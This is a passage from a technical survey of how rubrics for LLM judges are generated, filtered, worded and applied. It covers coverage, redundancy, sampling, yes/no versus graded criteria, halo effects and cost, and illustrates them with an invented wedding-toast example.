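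GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria and did the matching, and no person checked its decisions. All four test tasks came from one field. The gap was large on each task, so it seems real for this kind of work, but its size could easily change with another matching method.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. F1 ranged from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1, depending on how the prompt defined a match.

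Their alternative tests coverage by editing answers instead of comparing the text of criteria. A model answers a question, then edits its answer as little as possible to pass every criterion in the generated rubric. If that rubric covers what the physicians wanted, the edited answer should also pass more of their criteria. Edits to satisfy rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve scores on the physicians' rubrics, and edits to satisfy rubrics from Opus 5 improved them slightly. When the model instead edited answers to fail the generated criteria, scores on the physicians' criteria dropped substantially. The generated rubrics therefore covered enough to detect a worse answer, but too little to guide an already decent answer towards what physicians wanted.

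### When two criteria are redundant

Redundant criteria waste judge calls and count the same quality more than once. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only how the points are distributed, not what the rubric evaluates. A criterion can depend on another without being redundant. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks provide different information.

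If two criteria both check for humour, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look redundant under the test. Removing both would leave humour untested, so the safe procedure is to remove one and then test the rest again.

Models don't reliably identify duplicate criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an attempt to combine several models' lists of suspected duplicates. Removing every criterion that any model call had flagged also removed distinct criteria, while removing only those that all the calls had flagged left duplicates behind.

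*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues against merging similar criteria. Its method has a model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact copies. If several roles independently stress the same thing, the repetition may show that it is important. That is reasonable if the roles are independent, but one model playing several roles may just repeat its habits. An explicit weight is also a clearer way to make a quality such as humour count double than two nearly identical criteria.

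Redundant criteria also cause problems in training. Rubric dropout ignores some criteria at random when computing a model's reward, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any particular one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that redundancy prevents this from working. If three criteria test humour and each has an independent 30% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 2.7% of the time. Grouping them, so that they are all kept or all left out, restores the 30% chance.

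### Splitting broad criteria with RRD

A rubric can also have poor coverage because its criteria are too broad. For example, "Is funny" might apply to nearly every toast a good model writes, so it wouldn't help choose between them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD).

RRD starts with eight sample responses to the prompt, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments. A model reads them and proposes yes/no criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "is funny" into "includes a joke that only fits Kwame" and "has a funny closing line".

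Two filters then remove criteria. The first discards any criterion that favours a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o, and the second discards any that overlaps substantially with existing criteria. The cycle of splitting and filtering stops after a set number of rejections, 15 in the main experiments. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

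The weak-model filter is a rough guide to quality. If GPT-4o tends to write longer toasts, the filter could discard the criterion "lasts at most two minutes", even though the user asked for it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes prefer brevity or caution, and recommend turning off or adjusting the filter in those cases.

The criteria that remain can still be correlated. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a rubric will choose the wrong response from a pair. In the simplest case there are $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each favours the better response by an average of $\mu$, with random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. Then

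$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction acts as the number of independent criteria. With no correlation, 20 criteria count as 20. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria count as 2.5 and 20 count as only 3.0, and adding more would never bring the total to 3.4. So splitting criteria helps much less if the parts tend to be wrong together.

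RRD therefore gives correlated criteria less weight. It estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criterion scores without human labels and sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Shen and colleagues call these whitened weights. Suppose two humour criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a length criterion is unrelated to both, and all three have the same variance. The weights are 0.73, 0.73 and 1, so together the humour criteria count 1.45 times as much as length instead of twice as much. The method reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

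### Did the splitting help?

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on 350 JudgeBench pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, which contains about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge, in percent.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
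| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

A rubric written from the prompt alone made the judge about 12 points worse on both benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B showed a similar drop. In RubricBench, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that judges gained slightly from their own criteria. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. On a hard mathematics problem, the better response is usually the one with the right answer, and a criterion such as "explains each step clearly" can easily favour a fluent but wrong response. That doesn't explain the drop on PPE, though, where people chose the response they preferred.

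Most of the JudgeBench improvement came from showing sample responses to the model, before any splitting. Accuracy depended heavily on which models wrote those samples. With whitened weights, it was 73.3% when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini, 72.4% for Gemini alone, 62.3% for GPT-4o alone and 60.3% for GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have solved problems that GPT-4o couldn't, so a rubric based on its responses could have contained the right answer. Some of RRD's advantage on JudgeBench may therefore come from a stronger model's help.

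PPE provides better evidence for splitting and filtering. A rubric based on sample responses did worse there than no rubric, and RRD with equal weights scored 6.5 points higher than that rubric. The 2.5-point gain from whitened weights is also more convincing on PPE, because the other benchmark's 350 pairs are too few to measure a difference of two or three points reliably.

The other ablation changed how many rejections RRD allows before it stops. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% at 15 rejections to 66.3% at 20. With whitened weights, it barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.1%. The theory predicts this if a longer search mostly adds correlated criteria, though the differences are again small for 350 pairs.

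### Compressing a pool with Auto-Rubric

Auto-Rubric, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, builds one general rubric from many examples of human preferences. For each pair of responses, a model writes criteria that explain why people preferred one of them. If a judge applying these criteria picks the other response, the model revises them, up to ten times. Criteria from all the pairs go into a pool.

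To choose a compact set $R$ from the pool, Auto-Rubric uses the coding rate, a measure of how widely the criteria's embeddings spread out:

$$\mathcal{C}(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second criterion with an unrelated meaning raises the rate by 0.29, while a near-paraphrase (cosine similarity 0.95) raises it by only 0.04 and an exact copy adds nothing.

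At each step, the method adds the criterion that raises the coding rate most. It processes the preference pairs in batches of ten and stops after two batches in a row bring almost no gain. In the main experiment, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then grouped under five broad headings.

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 75.6% with no rubric, 79.1% with criteria chosen at random from the pool, and 82.3% with criteria chosen by coding rate. On RM-Bench, the figures were 85.7%, 86.8%, and 88.1%. About half the improvement came from using criteria from the pool, and the other half came from choosing a varied set of them.

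Coding rate has the opposite weakness to recurrence, because it favours criteria that differ from the others even if they are irrelevant. For example, "Mentions the price of the venue" would add variety to a toast rubric. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found a related problem when choosing a few benchmarks to represent many. Entropy, a similar measure of variety, favoured benchmarks that were hard to predict from those already selected, whether or not they helped predict the rest. Measures that directly rewarded coverage of the remaining benchmarks usually worked better. Auto-Rubric is partly protected against irrelevant criteria because its criteria must first explain a real human preference.

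Xie and colleagues conclude from the early stopping point that a small set of principles governs human preferences. That may hold for general qualities in everyday conversation, but specialised work has many narrower requirements. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases and about 30 criteria per case, roughly 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, and about 60% appear in 20 or fewer.

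### Choosing criteria while judging

Developers can also make fewer judge calls by choosing criteria one at a time as the verdicts come in. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) borrows a method from adaptive exams, where each question depends on the candidate's answers so far. A small network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The system then judges the current responses on the criterion predicted to be most informative about them, updates its estimate of their quality and chooses again.

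Yazdani and colleagues trained a small model using judgments on half the usual number of criteria, and it scored within 0.1 points of a model given standard training with all of them. Their method scored 1.7 points above standard training when it used every criterion, so judging only half lost roughly that gain.

This approach assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. That assumption can fail, as with Toast B, which fits the time perfectly but isn't funny at all. A criterion that nearly every response passes provides little information, so the system would tend to skip it, even if the rare failure is serious.

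### Sampling prompts for a rare criterion

A good set of criteria still needs enough prompts to test each one. Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts and humour matters for 4% of them. Only 20 prompts then test humour. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ cases, the standard error of its pass rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a pass rate of one half and 20 humour prompts, the standard error is about 0.11. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.72, so the model could be rather good or rather bad at humour. With 100 humour prompts, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the interval narrows to between 0.40 and 0.60. Reaching 100 by random sampling would take about 2,500 prompts, and searching specifically for humour prompts takes much less effort. With either method, the formula covers only the random variation in which prompts were drawn, and the judge's mistakes add further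 error.

In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the prompts into groups, called strata, and decide how many to take from each. Sampling in proportion to each group's natural size keeps the overall mix realistic but yields few prompts from rare groups. Taking equal numbers from each group makes the groups' score estimates similarly precise.

Equal numbers distort the overall average unless someone corrects for them. Suppose the new benchmark has 100 humour prompts and 400 others, and a model passes 50% of the first group and 90% of the second. The plain average is 0.82. In real use humour accounts for only 4% of requests, so the correct figure weights each group by its natural share:

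$$0.04 \times 0.50 + 0.96 \times 0.90 = 0.884$$

In this example, the extra humour prompts barely reduce overall precision. The standard error of the weighted average is 0.0145, compared with 0.0143 for 500 prompts drawn at random. The loss would be larger if oversampling many rare groups left fewer prompts for the common ones.

The weights require an estimate of how common each kind of prompt is, which a person or model has to produce by labelling a large collection of prompts. If the labeller overlooks requests where humour would be welcome but nobody asked for it, those requests will be missing from the humour group. Prompts can also belong to several groups, as the toast request does by testing humour, length and cultural awareness. One solution is to weight each prompt by one divided by its chance of being selected, which works however many criteria it tests.

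### How benchmarks divide their prompts

The right allocation depends on the purpose. To check its judges, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* sampled 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score, spread evenly over the judge's verdicts. This kept common verdicts from dominating the check, but it also means the agreement figures describe the balanced sample rather than the benchmark's usual mix of verdicts.

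*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) aims to estimate the overall benchmark score from fewer questions. It sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into groups of about equal size and takes the question nearest the middle of each group. It then weights each selected question by its group's share of the full benchmark.

When a group has fewer prompts than its share of places, one of the comparison methods in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) takes every prompt in that group and divides the unused places among the other groups. With 120 places and groups of 100, 100 and 10 prompts, it would take 55, 55 and 10.

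Another option is to write new prompts for the rare groups. *CoEval* (2026) generates prompts for every combination of chosen attributes, such as topic, difficulty and length. It guarantees each combination the same minimum number of prompts, rounded down to a whole number, and reports how many each one received. This minimum shrinks quickly as attributes are added. Four attributes with five values each make 625 combinations, so the guaranteed minimum in a benchmark of 500 prompts would be zero.

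Some benchmarks sample prompts separately for each criterion. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against 118 statements from the behavioural guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 20 prompts for each statement, or 2,360 in total. With 20 prompts, the standard error for a statement is about 0.11 at a pass rate of one half, so small differences between models on a single statement mean little.

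The prompts in SpecEval are also probably harder than a random sample would be. GPT-4.1 wrote many candidate prompts and answered them, and a judge scored its answers from 1 to 5. Ahmed and colleagues then chose prompts spread evenly across those scores, so the set includes many that GPT-4.1 had answered badly. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but the pass rates don't estimate how often a model breaks the guidelines in ordinary use. The selection may also have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage compared with models whose answers weren't used to choose the prompts.

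OpenAI's own benchmark covers more clauses with fewer prompts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe describe 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for its models. In one, the user asks for three haiku, but the model should write only one because the developer has told it to answer only with a single haiku.

This works out to fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to estimate a pass rate for any one of them. Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a low-resolution view. They also warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by the importance of each prompt or by how common each situation is in real use. They recommend comparing models on whole sections of the guidelines instead, where each score is based on more prompts.

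## Writing criteria: yes/no checks, graded levels and wording

After developers choose what to test, they have to word it as criteria. Cultural awareness matters in a wedding toast in Accra, but the criterion "Is culturally aware" doesn't specify what a judge model should look for, and two judges could interpret it quite differently.

### What a usable criterion needs

Each criterion should test one thing. If a toast is funny but not warm, the criterion "is funny and warm" gets a no, and the verdict doesn't show which half failed.

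A criterion should also contain everything the judge needs to reach a verdict. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) is a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, most of them with rubrics. Under its rules, a criterion should say "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" rather than the same sentence without the 12 metres, because a judge can check the longer version without the reference answer. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, depends on this because its judge sees only the response and one criterion, never the original request. For the toast, a judge needs outside knowledge of what the names mean to check "explains the couple's names correctly". A better version adds that Kwame is a name for a boy born on a Saturday and Esi for a girl born on a Sunday.

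If a criterion has levels, two readers should be able to tell neighbouring levels apart. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scale for how logical a story is. At level 3 the story "roughly makes sense", and at level 4 it "largely makes sense, except one or two things". Two careful readers of a story with three small absurdities could easily choose different levels.

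Rao and Callison-Burch take a further requirement from educational research, that a criterion should measure the quality it was written to measure. Their software can't check this, so the criterion's author has to. Patel and colleagues caught some bad wording by trying their criteria on several judge models and rewriting those on which the judges kept reporting low confidence. This method won't catch a criterion that judges misread confidently.

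### One vague criterion written two ways

"Is culturally aware" could become a graded criterion with five described levels.

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Insults or stereotypes the guests, whatever else it does well |
| 2 | Insults nobody, but gets a custom or a name wrong |
| 3 | Makes no mistakes, but would suit a wedding in any country |
| 4 | Includes at least one accurate detail chosen for these guests |
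| 5 | Builds its main story or its good wishes around such details |

It could also become five yes/no checks:

- contains no joke that relies on a stereotype about Ghanaians
- states nothing false about Ghanaian customs or the couple's names
- acknowledges both families
- includes a detail that would be out of place at a wedding in another country
- explains any office reference that the families wouldn't understand

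Two more invented toasts each fail exactly one check, so both score 0.8. The first thanks both families and makes no mistakes, but it is bland and never mentions anything Ghanaian. The second is full of well-chosen details but has one joke based on a stereotype. The five levels separate them, giving the bland toast a 3 and the other a 1.

But the score of 1 doesn't show that removing a single joke would leave an excellent toast, while the checks make this obvious. The levels also combine two different qualities, avoiding offence and suiting the guests, in one scale. The checks, however, don't measure degree, so a toast that lists three Ghanaian dishes in passing gets the same yes on the fourth check as one whose whole story depends on the occasion. For this quality, it would probably work best to combine yes/no checks for insults and errors with a graded criterion for how well the details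 fit.

### The case for yes/no checks

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the inconsistency between judge models to broad criteria scored from 1 to 5. It replaces each criterion with a checklist. People first divide a quality such as fluency into parts and write a yes/no question for each part. GPT-4o then adds questions that cover new aspects or are more specific. For example, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" might lead to a more specific question about the spelling of proper nouns. GPT-4o also removes questions that overlap, don't measure the quality, or for which a yes would indicate worse text. The final score is the share of questions answered yes.

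They used 12 judge models to compare this with G-Eval, in which the judge gives each quality a single score. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings, the average rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48. The gain was 0.27 for Mistral-Small but only 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose much more, from 0.09 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations.

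Lee and colleagues also collapsed G-Eval's scores into yes and no, because two possible answers leave less room for disagreement than five. This improved its agreement, but a large gap remained, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking narrower questions rather than from the yes/no format.

*Ask, Don’t Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) describes BINEVAL, which automates more of the work. A model lists the requirements in a task's instructions and splits each one into yes/no questions, grouped by quality. The judge answers each question independently, and the share of yes answers gives a score for each quality and one overall. According to NotesByLex's summary, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BINEVAL with a Claude model reached an average rank correlation of 0.563 with human ratings on SummEval, the best of the methods compared. It led on coherence, consistency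 and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 did better on relevance, which is hard to break into independent checks. The two methods used different judge models in this comparison, so the questions may not account for all of the difference.

An older method in the same comparison, UniEval, asks one yes/no question for each quality. Its fluency scores had almost no correlation with human scores, so a yes/no question about a broad quality can be worse than a scale.

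Checklists don't always improve evaluation. *SESSE* (2026) describes a method that builds sub-questions from a judge's own past errors. On RewardBench, capable judges were not significantly more or less accurate with this method than when they reasoned and then gave one overall verdict. At its largest setting, the method needed about 282 calls per example instead of one, although capable judges did as well with a much smaller setting. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists helped only some of the time, and that even the unhelpful items often resembled ones people had written. The gains in *CheckEval* were smallest for some of the stronger judges, so checklists may improve accuracy less as judges get better.

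### When quality comes in degrees

A set of $n$ yes/no checks can produce $n+1$ different scores, so it can work as a scale, but only if some responses pass checks that others fail. For example, on a set of five demanding checks for humour, a dull toast with one decent joke would score zero, the same as a toast met with awkward silence.

Lee and colleagues tested groundedness in Topical-Chat, meaning whether a reply uses the facts supplied to it. The checklist tended to give poor replies uniformly low scores, and G-Eval's scale distinguished them better. Among good texts, the checklist usually did better. For instance, its correlation with human ratings of fluency was 0.34 on the better summaries, compared with 0.16 for G-Eval. They also expect yes/no answers to suit long texts less well, because one half of a text can be clear and the other confused.

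Graded criteria need level descriptions, which take effort to write. Murugadoss and colleagues tested how much these descriptions help by comparing judges given only the name of a quality with the same judges given its definition and a description of every level. The data covered 34 criteria from eight benchmarks. With the definition and descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.468 to 0.469. The correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352 for the small Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium.

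Full descriptions helped more with stories than with summaries. Averaged across the judges, they raised the correlation on SummEval only from 0.369 to 0.376, but on two sets of stories it rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. Some of the story criteria, such as surprise, were unusual. A judge has probably learned from its training roughly what a fluent summary is, so a description adds little. It is less likely to share the author's idea of what suits the guests at one wedding in Accra. These judges are several generations old, and newer ones may need less help or make better use of it.

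### Mixing types of criterion

Autorubric lets one rubric contain yes/no, graded and unordered criteria. An unordered criterion for the toast's length might offer "too short", worth 0.5, "fits", worth 1, and "too long", worth 0. It is unordered because the middle option is best, so a longer toast isn't necessarily a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately left out free numerical scores, such as 7.3 out of 10. They measure agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa for graded criteria and ordinary kappa for the other types.

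CHARM-100 contains 100 short chatbot conversations. Factual accuracy is a yes/no criterion, response length has unordered categories, and satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity are graded. Some responses combine strengths and weaknesses, such as natural wording with false content, to expose judges that rely on overall quality.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion in CHARM-100, had the highest exact agreement with the reference labels, at 87%, compared with the 38% to 58% reported earlier for graded criteria. This doesn't show that yes/no criteria are more reliable in general, because two options are easier to match by chance than five, and with only one yes/no criterion, we can't tell whether the format helped or factual accuracy was simply easier to judge. Naturalness, a graded criterion, had the highest kappa, at 0.72, compared with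 0.64 for factual accuracy, though the two criteria use different forms of kappa that aren't strictly comparable.

Although exact agreement on response length was 81%, the judge recognised only 14% of the responses labelled too wordy, compared with 70% of those labelled too brief. Such a judge would be little use for catching Toast A, whose main fault is its length. Rao and Callison-Burch advise using yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and graded ones where the steps between levels are meaningful. By that rule, the two-minute limit should be a yes/no criterion, and a word count would be enough to check it without a judge.

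### Criteria as small programs

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses code to score responses against whole rubrics, much as code can check a word count. A model translates each written criterion into a Python function once, and the functions then score every response without a judge. Unlike a plain checklist, a program can contain conditions. If a medical question mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the program can reward other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

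Three models wrote programs at each of three levels of access to text-processing tools, which made nine versions per benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method scored the preferred response higher.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| Qwen3-30B, written criteria | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Best of nine programs | 53 | 91 | 75 |
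| Worst of nine programs | 40 | 67 | 58 |

The programs were fast, with the quickest set taking about 0.009 seconds per response, compared with 1.7 seconds for the Qwen judge. But a different version came first on each benchmark, and a developer without labelled pairs wouldn't know which to choose. On the medical questions, even the best program was far behind GPT-5.5. The written criteria were also broad, with 5 to 14 for each whole benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how programs would compare with detailed criteria for a single prompt.

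A criterion can be written as a program only if code can detect the features that decide the verdict. Code can check a response's length or whether it includes Esi's name, but not humour, warmth or most of cultural awareness, because there are countless ways to achieve these and no list of words separates success from failure. A program for "is funny" would have to look for proxies, such as exclamation marks or phrases common in jokes, or call a language model, which would then be the judge again. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that very precise checks suit open-ended tasks less well, and that a model trained against a visible program could learn to trigger its checks without improving. The code can also contain ordinary mistakes. One function declared a maximum of 20 points when its parts added up to 19.

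### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* provides a list of nine rubric faults, called RIFT. Eight concern the criteria and the ninth their weights. The examples here are for the toast.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is suitably tasteful" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Explains the names correctly", without their meanings |
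| Several requirements in one | "Is funny, warm and under two minutes" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing tests humour |
| Misalignment | "Advises the couple on saving for a house" |
| Rigidity | "Opens with the story about the lunch schedule" |
| Redundancy | "Is funny" and "makes the guests laugh" |
| Hackability | "Mentions at least five Ghanaian customs" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Length counts for more than humour |

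*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, adds "low signal" to the list. A rubric has low signal when it gives nearly equal scores to responses of clearly different quality.

RIFT, a paper from Snorkel AI, tested whether software can recognise these faults by copying 60 expert-written rubrics and adding one of the eight criterion faults to each copy. Each rubric was then described by 17 measurements, such as how many of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 considered a criterion essential. A simple classifier using these measurements named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to read the rubric and name the fault, was correct 56.7% of the time. It recognised rubrics with no added fault only 18% of the time and never identified ungrounded verification.

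The classifier had an advantage over Claude, though, because it saw how the measurements had changed from the undamaged version, while Claude saw only the rubric and the task. Someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have an undamaged version to compare it with. The experiment also showed that automatic rubric scores can be misleading. Merging several criteria into one made the rubric worse but raised the average relevance of its criteria, because each merged criterion touched more of the task.

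### Reversing the scale or the question

A judge that follows the descriptions should choose the same level whichever number is attached to it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, without changing the descriptions. They converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6-s$ and compared it with the judge's normal score. Judges' scores also vary when nothing changes, so they used a second run with the normal scale as the baseline.

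On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B matched its own score 97.7% of the time when it used the normal scale again, but only 80.8% of the time when it used the reversed scale. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks.

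The results don't show which direction produced the better scores. "1 = excellent" is an unusual convention, and people would probably misread it sometimes too. Keeping 5 as the best level is safest. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both directions. This doubles the number of calls, but it reduced dependence on either direction without worsening agreement with people.

When Rao and Callison-Burch stopped shuffling the order of the options on CHARM-100, exact agreement fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each setup only once, so some of these changes are due to chance.

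A judge may also answer a yes/no criterion inconsistently when it is reworded as its opposite. If it says yes to "avoids insulting the families", it should say no to "insults the families". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that models often give inconsistent answers to opposite moral questions, such as whether they approve of something and whether they oppose it.

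### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict a judge's verdicts without seeing the responses. They used HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, which has separate criteria for each research question. Several small models answered the questions, and another, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the answers on each criterion. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the data to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone, without the question or answer, and tested it on the rest. It predicted the verdicts better than chance on both data sets, with scores above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, after corrections for unequal numbers of passes and failures.

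A perfect judge could produce the same result, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every toast names the couple, but few contain several jokes that depend on knowing them. Suppose half the criteria in a rubric are easy, each met by 90% of responses, and half are hard, each met by 10%. Anyone who could tell the easy criteria from the hard ones could correctly predict 90% of a perfect judge's verdicts without reading the responses. Being able to predict verdicts from a criterion's text shows that the two are associated, but not that the wording caused the verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association and say they haven't established a cause.

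They therefore ran two further tests on HealthBench. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for those from Llama.

These are poor results for that judge, and differences in difficulty between criteria can't explain the first result, because both answers in a pair were judged on the same criterion. But a judge that passes almost everything would also rarely change its verdict, whatever the wording. Some of the pairs may be faulty, since a small model wrote them and the researchers describe only a qualitative check. And a reversed criterion isn't always a true opposite. If a toast never mentions the groom's family, a correct judge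 would answer no to both "praises the groom's family" and "mocks the groom's family". Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would be more informative. If the text predicted those verdicts equally well, the most likely explanation would be that some criteria are harder to meet.

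## Judging criteria one at a time or all at once

A developer can send the judge model one criterion per call or the whole rubric in a single call. The choice affects the cost of judging. It may also affect the strength of the halo effect, in which a general impression of a response influences its scores on separate criteria.

### What halo looks like

Another invented toast, Toast C, is very funny. All its jokes are about Kwame's habits at the office. It gets nothing wrong about Ghana, but it would suit a wedding in any country, so it earns a 3 on the five-level scale for cultural awareness given earlier. A judge that has just given the toast 5 for humour might give it 5 for cultural awareness too.

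On the scale from 0 to 1 used for the earlier averages, a 3 counts as 0.5 and a 5 as 1, so the two unearned levels raise an average over five criteria by 0.1. They also hide the toast's main weakness, so nobody would think of adding a detail chosen for the guests. Halo can also lower a score. Toast B suits the guests, but a judge might mark it down for cultural awareness because it isn't funny.

People do this too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) traces the idea to a 1920 paper on human ratings by the psychologist Edward Thorndike.

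### How to measure it

The simplest measure of halo is the correlation between a judge's scores on two criteria. High correlations are a warning sign, but they don't prove halo, because good qualities often go together. Suppose four toasts deserve 1, 2, 4 and 5 for humour and 2, 1, 5 and 4 for cultural awareness. A perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.8 without any halo.

A better measure first subtracts an estimate of the score each response deserved, usually based on human ratings, and then checks whether the remaining errors on the two criteria are correlated. If the judge overrates the same toasts on both criteria and underrates the same others, a general impression is a likely cause. This depends on the human ratings being free of halo, which they often aren't. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone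 of the two human raters when judges and humans scored the same traits.

An experiment can avoid the problem. Researchers could rewrite the jokes in a toast to make them funnier, leave everything else alone and have the judge score both versions for cultural awareness. If the funnier versions score higher across many such pairs, the humour is probably responsible. It is hard to change only the humour, though, because a better joke about a Ghanaian wedding may well show more cultural awareness.

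### Two procedures and what they cost

In per-criterion judging, each call contains the instructions, the request, the response and one criterion, and the judge returns one verdict. In whole-rubric judging, one call contains every criterion, and the judge returns a list of verdicts. Halo seems more likely in whole-rubric judging because the judge produces each verdict from text that includes its earlier verdicts. Separate calls prevent this, but they can't remove halo entirely because the judge still reads the whole response and may form a general impression from it.

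In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025), a judge rates how well a passage answers a search query on four criteria (exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit), scoring each from 0 to 3 in a separate call. A fifth call combines the four scores into one label. Farzi argues that handling one criterion at a time makes the task easier, especially for small models such as Llama 3 8B. This is plausible, but Farzi compared the method with ones that ask for relevance directly, so the results don't show that four separate calls work better than one call covering the same four criteria.

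Suppose a developer wants to score 1,000 toasts on 20 criteria. The general instructions take 700 tokens (words or parts of words), and the request and toast together take 500. Each criterion takes 100 tokens, and each verdict with a short explanation takes 50. An output token costs five times as much as an input token. These figures are invented but realistic enough to illustrate the costs.

| | Per-criterion | Whole-rubric |
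|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Input tokens | 26 million | 3.2 million |
| Output tokens | 1 million | 1 million |
| Cost, in millions of input tokens | 31 | 8.2 |
| Cost if the separate calls use caching | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even without caching, 20 times as many calls cost only 3.8 times as much, because both procedures produce the same 20,000 verdicts and output is the expensive part.

Caching reduces the difference further. Many providers store their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. With $S$ tokens of shared text, $n$ criteria of $c$ tokens each and a cached price that is a fraction $f$ of the normal one, the input cost per response is

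$$S + (n-1)fS + nc$$

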